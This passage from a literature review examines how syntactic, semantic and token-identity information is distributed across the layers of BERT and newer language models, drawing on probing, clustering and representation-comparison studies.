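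BERT-large comes closer to a transition. With the linear probe, 42% of its loss falls in the third quarter of the network (relative depth 0.5 to 0.75). With the nonlinear probe, only 33% falls there, and slightly more (35%) falls in the last quarter. The concentration of loss just above the middle therefore probably reflects a change in how easily a weighted sum can pick out the lemma, more than a loss of the lemma itself.

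Most of the rows describe the same published network, BERT-base. Their agreement is good evidence that the result does not depend on one measure, but weak evidence about other networks.

At least one paper reports a sharp change in BERT, between layers 1 and 2. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) describes linear probes for four argument-structure constructions, which are sentence patterns that link a verb to its participants, such as the one in "she gave him the onion". Probe accuracy is at or near chance (25%) at layer 1. At layer 2, it exceeds 90% for the subject, verb, object, determiner and classification token, and it stays above 90% up to layer 12.

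A steep transition would produce this kind of curve, but the rise comes too early to be in the middle of the network. The paper calls it a "Sharp Rise in Middle Layers", although layer 2 of 12 has a relative depth of only 0.17. The chance-level score at layer 1 is also surprising, because a verb like "give" often suggests its construction without context, and other studies find the verb's identity easy to read at that depth. Other researchers should replicate the result before anyone relies on it.

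Syntax can also build up over many layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025) reports that small units, such as a subject noun phrase, emerge in BERT's lower layers, and that higher layers gradually combine them into the structure around the main verb. If so, the layer where syntax seems to appear depends on which part of the structure a probe tests, and a probe for noun phrases would place it lower than a probe for whole clauses.

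### Disagreement about what the middle layers hold

Rogers and colleagues found wide agreement that syntax is most prominent in BERT's middle layers, but the layers they cite are mostly above the centre. Hewitt and Manning reconstructed the depth of words in syntactic trees best from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base (relative depth 0.5 to 0.75) and layers 14 to 19 of BERT-large (0.58 to 0.79). Goldberg found the best results for subject-verb agreement around layers 8 and 9 (0.67 to 0.75).

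Researchers agree less about simple syntax. Tenney and colleagues place it in the early layers, and Jawahar and colleagues found lower layers more useful for chunking, the task of dividing a sentence into short phrases. But Liu and colleagues found that chunking and part-of-speech tagging both work best in the middle layers of BERT-base and BERT-large. Rogers and colleagues point out that the three studies used different sets of tasks. The studies also summarized their results differently. A task can gain most of its accuracy in the lower layers and still peak in the middle, so "early" and "middle" may both correctly describe the same results.

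The location of semantics is even less clear, because the term covers too many properties to have one location. Jawahar and colleagues assign semantics to the higher layers, a conclusion that Rogers and colleagues find surprising. Only one of the semantic tasks in Jawahar's study had its best score at the last layer, while three others peaked around the middle and were considerably worse by the top. But Cui and colleagues found that another kind of semantic information, relations from the commonsense database ConceptNet, is encoded worst in the early layers and better towards the top.

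In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformer language models. They recorded where syntactic information was strongest in 56 probing studies, and it was most often in the middle layers. They stress that these studies usually describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers, not confined to them. They describe the change with depth as gradual and overlapping, and note that the line between "middle" and "upper" layers is somewhat subjective and varies between studies.

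Graichen and colleagues counted peaks, which do not show where a transition happens. Their count also provides less independent evidence than one might expect from 56 studies, because BERT alone supplies 30% of the results in the whole review. Finally, the count covers syntax, but semantic roles involve both syntax and meaning, and the review found far less research on phenomena of that kind.

### Grouping vectors without role labels

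A probe can find only the property researchers train it to find. Clustering avoids this limit by grouping vectors that are close together. Researchers then look for what the members of each group have in common.

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, did this for BERT-base with about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles. At each layer, they started with each vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two clusters whose merger least increased the variation within clusters, until 1,000 remained. People examined 279 last-layer clusters and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. Many were more specific than the labels in any standard set. For example, one cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and a closely related one contained decimals used for sums of money.

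Examining every layer by hand would have taken too much work, so Dalvi and colleagues compared the layers using labels instead. They counted a cluster as matching a category if at least 90% of its words belonged to that category. Clusters of words that share a sequence of letters are most common at the embedding layer, and their number falls steadily through the higher layers. Clusters that match parts of speech, phrase types or supertags are rare in the lower layers and most common in the middle and higher ones.

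This apparent shift from the form of a word to its function comes from a plot in which Dalvi and colleagues show each category as a share of its own maximum over the layers. On that scale, a falling curve and a rising one must cross, as in the invented example. The categories also differ greatly in how common they are. Layer 12 has 1,000 clusters, of which 297 match a part of speech, 96 a semantic tag and 20 a letter sequence.

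The sample also cannot show whether token identity fades. It excludes words that occurred only once or more than ten times. Clusters contain 210 occurrences on average, and a cluster of that size must include at least 21 different words, even at layer 0. The falling curve therefore measures similarity of spelling.

Clusters that match categories in WordNet, a database of word meanings, are more common at the embedding layer and become less common after the middle layers. Clusters that match LIWC, a list of words sorted by psychological category, also become less common after the middle layers. In the lower layers, such clusters group words for family relations or for directions in space. The upper layers therefore group words less by dictionary meaning and more by their function in a sentence, which also does not fit a steady move from form to meaning.

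*TopoAlign*, a tool for visually comparing sets of vectors, gives a more direct view of word identity. Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) used it on 4,872 words, mostly prepositions, with labels such as Time, Theme and Manner. For example, "like" is a Theme in a sentence about something that seems healthier and a Manner in one about feeling as if in heaven. These labels are closer to semantic roles than most of the categories in the clustering study.

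The tool sorts the vectors by length into 50 overlapping bands, clusters the vectors within each band, and links any clusters that share vectors. Linked clusters form a component. At layer 3, each component consists mainly of one word, with that word's different labels mixed together. By layer 7, most components consist mainly of one label, though many labels are still split across several components. By layer 12, the components for each label have largely merged, so different words with the same label are mostly in the same component.

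Yan and colleagues give the clearest picture of vectors regrouping from word to role, and the first part of the change happens between layers 3 and 7 (relative depths of 0.25 and 0.58). However, they had fine-tuned BERT-base for six epochs on these same labels, which directly trains the last layer to separate them, and they describe the final grouping as aligned with the task. The published BERT might never merge the components in this way. Yan and colleagues also compared only layers 3, 7 and 12, mostly by eye, so the regrouping between layers 3 and 7 could be sudden or spread evenly over four layers.

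Nor does regrouping mean that the word has gone, since a linear probe might still tell "for" and "since" apart within one component.

### A dip in the middle of newer models

The most direct evidence that something unusual happens in the middle layers comes from models much larger than BERT. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) studies two models that generate text, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two that produce vectors for comparing or searching texts, Qwen3-Embedding and KaLM-Embedding.

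Their test of token identity is close to the one needed to settle the question for BERT. For each layer, they trained a linear map to predict a token's input embedding from its hidden vector, then compared the prediction with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. Accuracy is high in the earliest layers and lowest in roughly the middle half of the network. It partly recovers in later layers, then falls again near the end.

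To measure meaning, they used the hidden vectors for standard tasks such as classifying texts, retrieving relevant documents and judging whether two sentences mean the same. On most kinds of task, performance improves at first, gets worse at intermediate depths and then recovers near the top. In the two embedding models, performance stays level or rises slowly over those depths before improving sharply. The weak region is at relative depths of about 0.4 to 0.6. However, scores for reranking search results hardly change with depth, and scores for clustering texts generally improve but are very noisy.

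Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether vectors reflect meaning or shared words. One sentence is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake". A paraphrase says that the child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon, and in a distractor the child looks at the spoon and holds the cupcake. A model passes if its vectors for the sentence and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the vector for the distractor. When they averaged the vectors of all the tokens, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers before recovering. The embedding models did almost perfectly on an easier test that changed names, but had much more trouble when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as who does what to whom.

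In these models, measures of token identity and meaning often both get worse over the same middle layers and then recover. If the layers were simply replacing token identity with meaning, measures of meaning should improve where token identity fades. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the model suppresses the surface form before it has fully organised the meaning.

One possible explanation for the dip is compression, in which the vectors of a text come to vary along fewer directions. The dip coincides with compression in most of the models. But KaLM-Embedding, in which attention runs in both directions, has a similar dip while its compression hardly changes with depth, so compression cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that a few very large numbers dominate the vectors. Li and Subramani found such numbers in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with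 values of about 8,000 in one version of Qwen2.5, but the largest values in Llama 3 were only about 30 to 40.

Most of these tasks concern whole sentences, and none isolates semantic role. Rizwan and colleagues ran one test on single words, using a linear probe to identify word senses in Gemma 3. The probe also did worse at intermediate depths and then partly recovered. But semantic role could remain readable at a layer where performance on word senses and sentence similarity is poor.

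We can't assume that BERT has the same dip. Rizwan and colleagues did not probe its layers, and the models they did probe were trained differently. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 learned to predict the next token, so the top-layer vector for "onion" has to help predict whatever follows "onion". This training could lead them to discard information about the input token near the last layer. BERT predicts the token at the same position and, as the calculation for masked-word training showed, does better if its last layer still records a visible word.

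The results for BERT-base also look different. Semantic roles are easiest to read at layer 7 (relative depth 0.58), which is inside the range where the newer models do worst. Lemma accuracy also doesn't recover at the late depths where Li and Subramani report a recovery.

There is little evidence from newer models of BERT's type. Li and Subramani tested only one such model among their 25, the 24-layer DeBERTa V3 Large. Like BERT, it compresses its vectors gradually, with no collapse in the middle layers. As a group, BERT and DeBERTa lose lemma accuracy with depth faster than the text-generating models.

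DeBERTa does have one sudden change. Li and Subramani tried to alter the inflection that a vector represents, for instance from past tense to the "-ing" form, by adding the difference between the average vectors of the two forms. They then checked whether a trained classifier's prediction changed. This worked well at most depths in most models, but in DeBERTa it abruptly became less effective at a relative depth of about 0.75, whatever the size of the added vector. That depth is well past the middle of the network. The drop also concerns interventions on inflection, and it may have no counterpart for semantic role. The 25 models do not include ModernBERT, a redesign of BERT released in 2024.
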